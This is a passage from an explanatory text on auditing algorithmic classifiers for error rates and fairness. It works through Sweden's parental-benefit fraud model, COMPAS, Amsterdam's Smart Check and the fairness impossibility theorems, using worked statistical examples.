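| Rate | Calculation | Who wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Correct claims flagged ÷ all correct claims | An honest claimant, who wonders how likely a flag is |
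| False negative rate | Wrong claims missed ÷ all wrong claims | A taxpayer, who wonders how much gets through |
| False discovery rate | Correct claims flagged ÷ all flagged claims | An investigator with a flagged file, who wonders whether there is anything to find |

When a hospital uses a classifier to decide whom to offer extra care, the false negative rate matters most to patients, because a false negative is a sick person who gets no offer.

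### When most claims are correct

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are wrong. Its model flags 80% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Claim is wrong | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| **Not flagged** | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |

The false positive rate is only 5%, but the false discovery rate is 75%, so about one flag in four is justified. Correct claims outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1, so even a small share of them can produce more flags than a large share of the wrong claims. Overall accuracy doesn't help in spotting this problem. The model classifies 94.7% of claims correctly, but a model that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly.

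If 20% of claims were wrong, the same model would make 16,000 justified flags and 4,000 mistaken ones, so four in five flags would be justified. So if an agency tests a model on claims its staff already found suspicious and then runs it on everyone, it should expect a much larger share of the flags to be mistaken than in the test. For the same reason, groups with different base rates generally cannot have equal rates on all three measures.

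### Why flagged cases are not enough

After investigating all 6,500 flags, the agency knows that 4,900 were mistaken, but it doesn't know about the 400 wrong claims that the model missed. If the model had missed 4,000 instead, the false negative rate would be 71% rather than 20%, but the files on the flagged claims would look the same. The false positive rate would rise only from 5.0% to 5.2%, because nearly all claims are correct in both cases. Comparing false positive rates between groups is harder, because the agency needs to know how many members of each group made correct claims.

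This is the problem of selective labels again, but a welfare agency can solve it more easily than a court because it can investigate people whom the model did not flag. A random sample of claims shows how common errors are overall and in each group. The same staff should check these claims as thoroughly as the flagged ones, preferably without knowing which claims the model flagged. Otherwise, the flagged claims may appear to contain more errors only because staff checked them more thoroughly.

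Random checks feel wasteful to investigators because most find nothing, and a small sample gives only a rough answer. If the agency checked 1,000 of the unflagged claims, it would expect to find about four wrong ones. If it found four, it could conclude only that the model had missed between 100 and 950 wrong claims. That is a false negative rate of 6% to 37%, which still rules out the model that misses 71%.

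### The Swedish Social Insurance Agency

Sweden pays a benefit to parents who stay home from work with a sick child. For years the Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, checked random claims with employers and preschools. In 2013 it began testing a machine-learning model to choose which claims to check, partly to make up for the end of a rule requiring a certificate of the child's absence. According to Försäkringskassan's *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2018), random checks fell from 93,150 claims in 2013 to 1,065 in 2017. The agency kept these to estimate how common errors were and to adjust the model.

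In 2017 the random checks found errors in 359 of the 1,065 claims, or 34%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Of the people the model picked, 64% had an error. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because the agency checked several claims from some of those people, but the model was clearly better than chance.

Errors were common because Försäkringskassan counted even tiny ones. In a closer review of 1,013 random claims, it found 269 that would have led to a wrong payment, 40 of them by only a matter of minutes. A count of fraud would be very different. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud in this benefit and reported 1,686 to the police. The next year prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains.

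The agency's supervisor, the Inspectorate for Social Security, obtained data on 6,129 people investigated in 2017, 1,047 of them chosen at random and 5,082 by the model. The inspectorate concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat applicants equally. The agency rejected this conclusion and later refused to give journalists the same data. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet got the data from the inspectorate through a freedom-of-information request and published their findings in November 2024.

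Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* explains how they calculated error rates from it. The data covered only people whom the agency had investigated, but a false positive rate for men requires the number of all male applicants without a mistake. The random sample made an estimate possible. Men made up 43.94% of it, so about 429,614 of that year's 977,730 applicants were men. Multiplying this by the share of men in the sample without a mistake gave the number the journalists needed. (The agency's own report counts only 904,248 applicants for the year. This does not affect comparisons between groups, because the total cancels out when one group's rate is divided by another's.)

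In the table below, a figure of 2 means the rate for the group named first was twice the rate for the other group.

| Groups compared | Selected by the model | Flagged despite making no mistake | Share of flags that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree and degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
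| Income below and above the median | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The evidence of bias is strongest for women. In the random sample, they made no more mistakes than men. Because the sample had only 1,047 people, women's true error rate could still be about six percentage points higher than men's, but that is too little to explain the gap in selection. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007), based on an earlier experiment, estimated that 19% of women's use of the benefit was excess, compared with 28% of men's.

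The model's flags were slightly less accurate for women than for men. This weakens one possible defense of the model, which is that it picked only about the riskiest 0.5% of applicants, and women might be overrepresented in that group even if they make no more mistakes than men on average. If that were the explanation, one would expect the flags to be equally accurate for both.

The evidence on the other three groups is more mixed. Flags on them were more often justified, and the published ratios imply that these groups also made mistakes more often in the random sample. That explains only part of the gap, because each group made up a larger share of the people flagged than of the people with mistakes in the random sample.

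The ratios also don't show how many people the model misclassified. If 64% of the 5,082 flags were justified, the model flagged about 1,800 of the roughly 650,000 applicants who had made no mistake, or 0.3%. By the same arithmetic, it missed about 99% of the people who had made one. The agency had the staff to check only a few thousand people, so this false negative rate is due more to limited staff than to the quality of the model.

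Lighthouse Reports used bootstrapping to test whether chance could explain the gaps. It drew 10,000 new samples from the data, allowing the same person to appear more than once in a sample, and counted how often a gap reversed. Even the smallest gaps, those in the share of justified flags, were statistically significant. But bootstrapping cannot fix flaws in the data, which were seven years old by the time of publication. The journalists never saw the model or its inputs, so they could not tell why it picked more women.

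#### The agency's objections

In 2018 the agency had questioned whether the inspectorate's tests were accepted ways of measuring equal treatment. It did not dispute the journalists' figures or method. It argued instead that a wrongful flag is no disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. But as Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* points out, the investigation itself delays payment, which left some parents without money for essentials. People with the highest scores went straight to investigators who assumed criminal intent. According to Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024), these investigators could search a person's social media accounts, get data from banks and schools, and interview neighbours.

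The agency also said its models are more accurate than random selection, which its own figures support. Its reason for secrecy, that disclosure would help people cheat, is weaker, because a parent probably could not use the error rates for women and men to avoid a check.

After the inspectorate's report, the agency designed its own fairness procedure. The agency first compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people flagged. The group fails if its share doubles, halves or changes by more than 30 percentage points from the sample to the people flagged. The agency checks accuracy only for groups that fail, by comparing a group's share of all flags with its share of justified flags. If these two shares differ by more than ten points, the agency refers the question to its legal department.

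When the journalists ran the 2017 data through this procedure, every group passed the second step, and only people with higher education failed the first, because their share had halved. The limits are very loose. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so the model could have picked 78 women for every 22 men before the men's share halved.

#### The end of the system

The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. In its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY cited the Lighthouse Reports article and asked what personal data the agency used, whether it used AI, and whether it had assessed the effects on data protection. The agency replied on 5 September that it had used a machine-learning risk profile but had withdrawn it just over a month earlier and had no plans to bring it back. In November IMY closed the case because the processing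 it meant to examine had ended. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) therefore contains no finding on whether the system was lawful, which the agency's own data protection officer had questioned in 2020.

The agency gave other reasons for the withdrawal, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. It said it had stopped using the profile so that it could check it against the EU's AI Act. It did not expect to need the profile again, because employers now send it data on absences, which it expects to be fairly accurate. If so, the agency will check directly whether a parent was at work instead of guessing from what similar parents did.

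### Combinations of groups

The inspectorate's data came in five versions, each with one characteristic, such as sex or foreign background. Nobody could link them, so nobody could calculate the error rate for women with a foreign background. Separate breakdowns can miss even an extreme problem. Imagine 1,000 people without a mistake in each of four groups, with these false positive rates:

| | Swedish background | Foreign background | Both |
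|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| **Men** | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| **Both** | 5% | 5% | 5% |

An auditor who compared women with men, and then foreign with Swedish backgrounds, would find perfect equality.

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made this kind of analysis well known. They tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs did best on lighter-skinned men and worst on darker-skinned women. Results for sex or skin colour alone would have understated the gap.

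Those programs sorted faces into two categories. Face recognition decides whether two photographs show the same person, so its errors are different. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive is a match between photographs of different people. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that the accuracy of most algorithms differed between demographic groups. In a later talk on NIST's tests up to 2026, Grother reported broad and lasting gains in accuracy, and named the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. A buyer therefore needs results for the exact version on offer. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* includes a table, last updated in March 2025, of how both error rates vary by age, sex and race.

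These figures are for comparing one photograph with another. The police usually search a gallery of photographs, and the risk of a false match grows with its size. NIST measures this risk by searching for people who are not in the gallery and counting the searches that return anyone. Suppose that photographs of different people match once in a million comparisons and that the comparisons are independent. Such a search of 100,000 photographs will return a wrong person about 10% of the time. For a group whose faces match wrongly three times as often, the figure is 26%.

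### Small groups

Breaking results down by combinations quickly leaves very few people in each group. Two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups and two categories of disability make 120 combinations, so a sample of 1,000 people has about eight in each. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 50 people and an error rate of 10%, the margin is about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 2% to 18%. Cutting the margin to 2 points would take about 860 people. The formula fails when an auditor finds no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. In that case, dividing 3 by the number of people gives an approximate upper limit, so with no errors among 50 people, the true rate could still be as high as 6%.

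The *n* in the formula is the number of people in the rate's denominator. For a false negative rate, these are the people whose claims were wrong. If only 2% of a group's claims are wrong, the agency has to check about 2,500 random claims from that group to find 50 wrong ones. Many reports of "no significant difference" for a small minority mean only that the sample was too small to detect one.

Testing many groups can produce false alarms. At the conventional 5% significance level, an auditor who tests 120 groups should expect about six, even if the model treats everyone alike. The auditor can instead choose a few combinations of traits in advance, based on complaints or past discrimination, and sample extra people from those groups. If a wider search finds an alarming result, the auditor can test it on new data before anyone acts on it.

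### Weighing errors by harm

Error rates count all mistakes of one kind equally. To decide whether a system is worth running, an agency also has to estimate how much harm the mistakes do. In the example with 100,000 claims, suppose each investigation costs €100 and each wrong claim stopped saves €500 (both figures are invented). The 6,500 investigations cost €650,000 and save €800,000, a gain of €150,000, or about €31 for each of the 4,900 people flagged by mistake. If the delayed payment and questioning harm these people by more than that on average, the system does more harm than good.

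Equal false positive rates can still mean unequal harm, because a poor parent may miss the rent when a payment is three weeks late, while a wealthy one may not notice. An auditor should also count ordinary caseworker checks separately from fraud investigations, which were very different experiences in Sweden.

A false positive in face recognition may lead to an arrest, while a false negative may mean having to type a password. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. This count cannot be turned into an error rate without the number of searches. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when she was detained for 11 hours for a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The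 harm to her also depended on the police, who had evidence that the match was wrong.

### When nobody recorded the group

All of these comparisons require knowing who belongs to which group. American mortgage lenders have to record applicants' race, but most other lenders are generally not allowed to. Those lenders can estimate it from the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to a group, then adjust the estimate for the applicant's address by multiplying odds. A model can infer ethnicity from a district and a grocer in the same way.

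Without names, an analyst can compare whole areas. Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, tested whether the credit scores of about 500,000 people in North Carolina were related to the racial make-up of their ZIP codes. They used census data and data on mortgage applicants, because the people in an area who apply for credit may differ from other residents. Courts may not accept area averages as evidence. In 1980 a federal court in Georgia found that a plot of the oil company Amoco's credit approvals against the non-white share of each Atlanta ZIP code was not enough to establish even an initial case of discrimination.

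An audit that estimates group membership can understate a real disparity. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 10% of sound borrowers in a minority and 5% of those in the majority. An auditor assigns each borrower to the likelier group, and the assignment is wrong for 20% of those placed in the minority and 10% of those placed in the majority. If these errors are unrelated to the refusals, the auditor will measure rates of 9% and 5.5%, a gap of 3.5 percentage points instead of 5.

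Estimating borrowers' ethnicity from their addresses can also exaggerate a gap between groups when the address affects the lending decision too. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 12% of sound borrowers in one district and 4% elsewhere, whatever their ethnicity. Half of the minority's sound borrowers live in that district, as do a fifth of the majority's. The model therefore wrongly refuses 8% of the minority's sound borrowers and 5.6% of the majority's, a gap of 2.4 points. An auditor who counts everyone in the district as minority and everyone else as majority will measure 12% and 4%, a gap of 8 points. To find out whether an estimated gap is too large or too small, the auditor can ask a random sample of borrowers for their ethnicity, where the law allows it, and compare the answers with the estimates.

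European agencies face a similar gap in their data. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) covers seven agencies, including Försäkringskassan, and finds uncertainty about how to look for discrimination without breaking data protection rules. Försäkringskassan now screens its risk profiles for potentially discriminatory indicators before using them. This may catch an obvious proxy, but it doesn't measure how many people the finished profile wrongly flags. The audit office suggests that some agencies could compare results by country of birth and parents' country of birth, which the law does not always treat as sensitive data. It recommends grouping countries by region, because "born abroad" combines people who may face prejudice with others who face none, and their average can look normal.

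## Choosing which inequality to remove

An audit that counts errors by group often finds several gaps, and they may not all disadvantage the same group. The organisation then has to decide which gap matters most, which researchers describe as choosing a fairness standard. This choice is mainly moral. The organisation cannot avoid it by adopting every standard, because no realistic classifier can fully meet them all when base rates differ between groups.

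### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over fairness standards concerns COMPAS, a program from the American company Northpointe that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people. They obtained scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years.

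ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts, treating a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person will reoffend and a new arrest as proof that the person did.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Scored 5 or more, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
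| Scored below 5, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those who scored 5 or more | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a score of 5 or more. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

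Northpointe replied that this was the wrong test, because a judge who sees a score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend. Among defendants who scored 5 or more, Black and white defendants reoffended at roughly the same rate, as the last row shows. Researchers call this predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica found that Black and white defendants also reoffended at similar rates at each individual score, a property called calibration.

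A flaw in ProPublica's data affects Northpointe's defence more than ProPublica's accusation. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the data set included too many reoffenders, because ProPublica had misapplied its two-year cutoff. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change. Assuming they don't change at all, the share of people scoring 5 or more who reoffended falls from 61% to about 52%.

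### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' findings were compatible, using an equation that follows from the definitions alone. Let *p* be a group's base rate, TPR the share of its true cases that the classifier catches, and PPV the share of its flags that are justified, which is one minus the false discovery rate. In a group of *N* people there are *pN* true cases, and the classifier catches TPR × *pN* of them. For every justified flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones, so the number of mistaken flags is

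TPR × *pN* × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing this by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who are not true cases gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For COMPAS, the equation gives false positive rates of 0.449 for Black defendants (1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720) and 0.235 for white defendants (0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523). Base rates have the largest effect, making the first factor 1.63 times as large for Black defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, which widens the gap.

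If COMPAS had had a PPV of 61% and a TPR of 62% for both groups, it would still have wrongly flagged 42% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 26% of the white defendants who did not.

Northpointe could have closed the gap and kept PPV equal, but Chouldechova calculated that the tool would then have missed about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. Northpointe could instead have given up equal PPV, for example by setting a higher threshold for Black defendants. If both error rates for Black defendants had matched those for white defendants, 70% of the Black defendants above the threshold would have reoffended, compared with 59% of the white ones. A judge would then have had reason to take the same result more seriously for a Black defendant.

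Chouldechova thought it might sometimes be better to give up equal positive predictive value (PPV), because error rates determine who bears the penalties. For example, if a score of 5 or more added 12 months to a sentence, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants who would not have reoffended.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. Suppose a score is calibrated in both groups, so that people with a score of 0.3 turn out to be true cases 30% of the time in each. The scores in each group then add up to its number of true cases. Let *y* be the average score of the true cases and *x* the average score of everyone else, and suppose that both averages are the same in the two groups. In a group with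 base rate *p*,

*py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, and therefore *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*).

The left side of the second equation is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 0, *y* is 1 and the fraction is undefined. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to a program's.

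### Reasons for and against each standard

Equal selection rates, or statistical parity, mean that the classifier picks the same share of each group. This standard is useful when nobody trusts the labels, because an employer can count who got an interview without knowing who would have done the job well. American employment regulators use a looser version called the four-fifths rule. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains that a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact.

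However, an employer could meet the standard by interviewing the best tenth of the men and a random tenth of the women. The standard can also harm people when the groups have different needs. If a disease is twice as common in one group, a hospital that offers treatment to equal shares of both may leave more patients untreated in that group. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows that when base rates differ, a classifier can have both equal selection rates and equal error rates only if it flags true cases no more often than non-cases, which makes it useless. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, 2026) therefore advises checking the base rates before requiring equal selection rates.

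The argument for equal false positive and false negative rates is that people with the same outcome deserve the same treatment, so an honest claimant from one group should not face more suspicion than an honest claimant from another. But an auditor needs reliable labels to know who was honest, and the rates also depend on who else is in the group. Suppose an agency flags 100 of a group's 1,000 honest claimants because their earnings are irregular. If another 1,000 honest claimants with simple pensions join the group and the agency flags none of them, the false positive rate falls from 10% to 5%, even though the first 100 are no better off.

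Calibration makes it reasonable to treat people with the same score alike. If a score of 0.3 meant a 30% risk for men and a 15% risk for women, a lender would have an incentive to consider sex as well as the score. But even a crude score can be calibrated. If half the applicants in a minority have steady jobs and a 5% risk of default, and the other half have a 35% risk, a score of 0.20 for all of them is calibrated for the group. A lender that refuses everyone above 0.15 would then turn away all the steady workers because it ignored their jobs. Calibration also depends on the label. The hospital model that predicted costs was close to calibrated for costs, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

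The fourth standard, individual fairness, comes from a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues and requires similar predictions for similar people. It fits the way people usually complain, since a rejected applicant is more likely to point to a successful rival than to a group average. The hard part is deciding who is similar. *Machine Bias* compares two people arrested in Florida for thefts of about $80 each. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter. She had a record of juvenile misdemeanours, and COMPAS gave her an 8. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted some tools. He had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and COMPAS gave him a 3. The value of the goods makes the two look alike, Prater's record makes him look riskier, and Borden's age makes her look riskier. Someone has to decide how much each should count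 before the standard can be applied. (Prater went on to commit grand theft, while Borden had no new charges two years later.)

One sensible approach is to ask whom each kind of mistake harms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor interprets using a single threshold.

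Sometimes an organisation can meet two standards and let the harmless errors differ between groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) describe a school that wants to tutor equal numbers of students from two groups without missing a larger share of struggling students in one group than in the other. Suppose each group has 100 students, with 20 at risk of failing in one and 10 in the other. If the school tutors 24 from each group and reaches 16 and 8 of those at risk, it meets both aims, because it reaches 80% of the at-risk students in each group. The false discovery rates, meaning the shares of tutored students who were not at risk, are 33% and 67%, but these errors only lead to some unnecessary tutoring.

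### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A welfare investigation is harder to classify because it is a second look that can itself do harm. Amsterdam had to choose a standard for such investigations when it began designing Smart Check in 2019, a model meant to take over from caseworkers in selecting which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* lists the city's aims: to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and outperform the caseworkers.

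More than half of Amsterdam's investigations into welfare applications found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city expected the model to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing debt as more important than catching as many fraudsters as possible, because people who receive too much have to pay it back.

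The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution for each characteristic and adds them up, so staff can see what raised a score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee would then check whether the flag was justified, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

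The city chose the false positive share as its fairness standard because officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the total number of people in the group. Officials rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on efficiency. The false positive share was also practical because the city could calculate it by investigating only the flagged applications.

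The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age. It still opposed the experiment and in March 2022 called for an end to it, arguing that a model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

#### The first test and the reweighting

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

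The city then reweighted the training data to break the link between non-Western nationality and the "investigation-worthy" label. Afterwards, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking applications to investigate. But the city had corrected only for nationality and had not considered whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and that reweighting widened the gap.

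#### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. (The Algorithm Register dates this pilot from April to July, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August.) The bias had reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

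The extra investigations probably came from inflated scores, as in Rotterdam. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Correcting for that difference alone would turn a score of 0.56 into a probability of about 9%. A higher threshold would have meant fewer flags.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and part of it could be chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, a 22% difference between the sexes would mean it wrongly flagged about 11% of women and 9% of men. That gap of two percentage points is within the margin of error of about three points. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of all applicants, the gap would be six points with a margin of about 4.5, and would be unlikely to arise by chance.

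It is also unclear whether the city could compare the model with its caseworkers during the pilot. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so no comparison was possible.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model. The project's academic adviser recommended ending it. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the adviser saw an inevitable risk of automating unequal treatment and too little evidence that the model was useful enough to justify that risk. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

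The lack of benefit was a stronger reason to stop than the bias. If the model had greatly reduced needless investigations, the city would have had to weigh that benefit against the bias, but the model led to more of them. Stopping did not make the process fair, though. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased.

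### The identity applied to Smart Check

Lighthouse Reports published error rates for the original model, before reweighting. The last two rows of this table follow from the others.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
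| Implied base rate | 47% | 60% |
| Implied share of true cases caught | 44% | 59% |

Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of applicants whose applications did not need investigating. For Dutch applicants this is 13.70/25.86, or 53%, so the base rate, the share whose applications did need investigating, is 47%. The identity then gives 0.889 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 0.259 for Dutch applicants and 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 0.439 for non-Dutch applicants, which match the published false positive rates.

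Lighthouse Reports does not specify which results the figures describe. It had results for the training and test data, the first test on recent applications, and the pilot. The high base rates suggest the training and test data, but the false positive share is 1.29 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, which fits the 30% difference reported for the first test. If the figures come from past investigations, they are a poor guide to how often the model would flag ordinary applicants.

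The city's chosen standard can treat honest people unequally. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.70% of all applicants in each group, it would have met the standard. But the false positive rate would have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones, because true cases were more common among non-Dutch applicants. If true cases had made up 5% of one group and 7% of the other, the two rates would have been almost equal. The choice between false positive share and false positive rate therefore matters most when true cases are common.

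### What the theorem rules out

Reweighting Smart Check narrowed the gap in wrongful flags but widened the gap in false discovery rates. Lighthouse Reports presents this as mathematically guaranteed, like a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing one bias always increases another. But the theorem proves only that the gaps cannot all be zero when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. If they are all well above zero, some can shrink without others growing, and a better model can shrink them all.

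Suppose the city had cancelled, at random, one in six of Smart Check's flags on non-Dutch applicants. The next table uses Smart Check's figures to compare the resulting gaps between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants with the original ones. The last column shows a hypothetical model that catches 80% of true cases in both groups and has a false discovery rate of 10%.

| Gap in percentage points | Original model | After random cancellations | More accurate model |
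|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| False positive rate | 18 | 11 | 5 |
| False discovery rate | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| True cases caught | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| True cases among people not flagged | 12 | 14 | 9 |

The random cancellations reduce the gap in false positive rates without worsening the gap in false discovery rates or selection rates, although Lighthouse Reports writes that reducing the first gap must worsen at least one of the other two. No city should adopt them, because they treat people differently by nationality, drop some true cases and worsen the gap in the last row. The more accurate model reduces all five gaps.

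Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain when the whack-a-mole picture holds. They consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. They measure miscalibration between groups and imbalance, meaning differences in average score between people from different groups who have the same outcome. Giving more weight to outcomes and scores where both groups are well represented, they prove that

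imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (group's share of true cases − its share of everyone else).

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between a person's score and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 60% and 40%. The first group then makes up 60% of the true cases and 40% of everyone else, a difference of 0.2. If the mean squared error is 0.20, the total of miscalibration and imbalance is 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04. If the score is also calibrated within each group, the whole total is imbalance, and people in the first group will score about 17 percentage points higher on average than people in the second group with the same outcome. Halving the mean squared error would halve this gap.

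A repair that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only move unfairness from one measure to another. Elzayn and Goldin found that many repairs largely did this in their experiments. A repair that lowers accuracy increases total unfairness. However, bias against a group on one measure can cancel out bias in its favour on another, so a small total doesn't prove that every gap is small.

#### Accepting small gaps

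An organisation may not need exact equality. With base rates of 20% and 25%, a classifier that catches 60% of true cases and has a PPV of 70% in both groups will have false positive rates of 6.4% and 8.6%. Many agencies could accept that difference. Bell and colleagues found that many models can meet three supposedly incompatible standards if small gaps are acceptable, even with a moderate difference in base rates. They suggest that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be satisfactory, depending on the use. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) developed a method for adjusting a finished model, which improved results on three fairness standards at once with little loss of performance.

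This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved that the smaller the permitted gaps, the closer the base rates must be to equal or the predictions to perfect. COMPAS is too inaccurate, and the groups' base rates too far apart, for a small tolerance to help. Even with equal PPV and TPR, its false positive rates would differ by 16 percentage points.

A tolerance in percentage points can also be far too loose when flags are rare. The Swedish model flagged only about 0.3% of parents who had made no mistake, so it would pass a two-point test even though parents with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. An organisation should check the ratio as well as the difference.

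*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair, since a model that passes every test on the list may still fail one that was left out. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, had already applied similar reasoning to Smart Check, arguing that reweighting by nationality might still leave the model unfair to women with a migration background, and that fixing this might leave it unfair to people in certain postcodes.

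### When the base rates come from biased labels

The impossibility results concern recorded outcomes, so a critic can reply that the groups' true base rates may be equal and that biased labels may have produced the recorded difference. Chouldechova acknowledged this problem for COMPAS, where the label is a new arrest and many offenders are never caught. She cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

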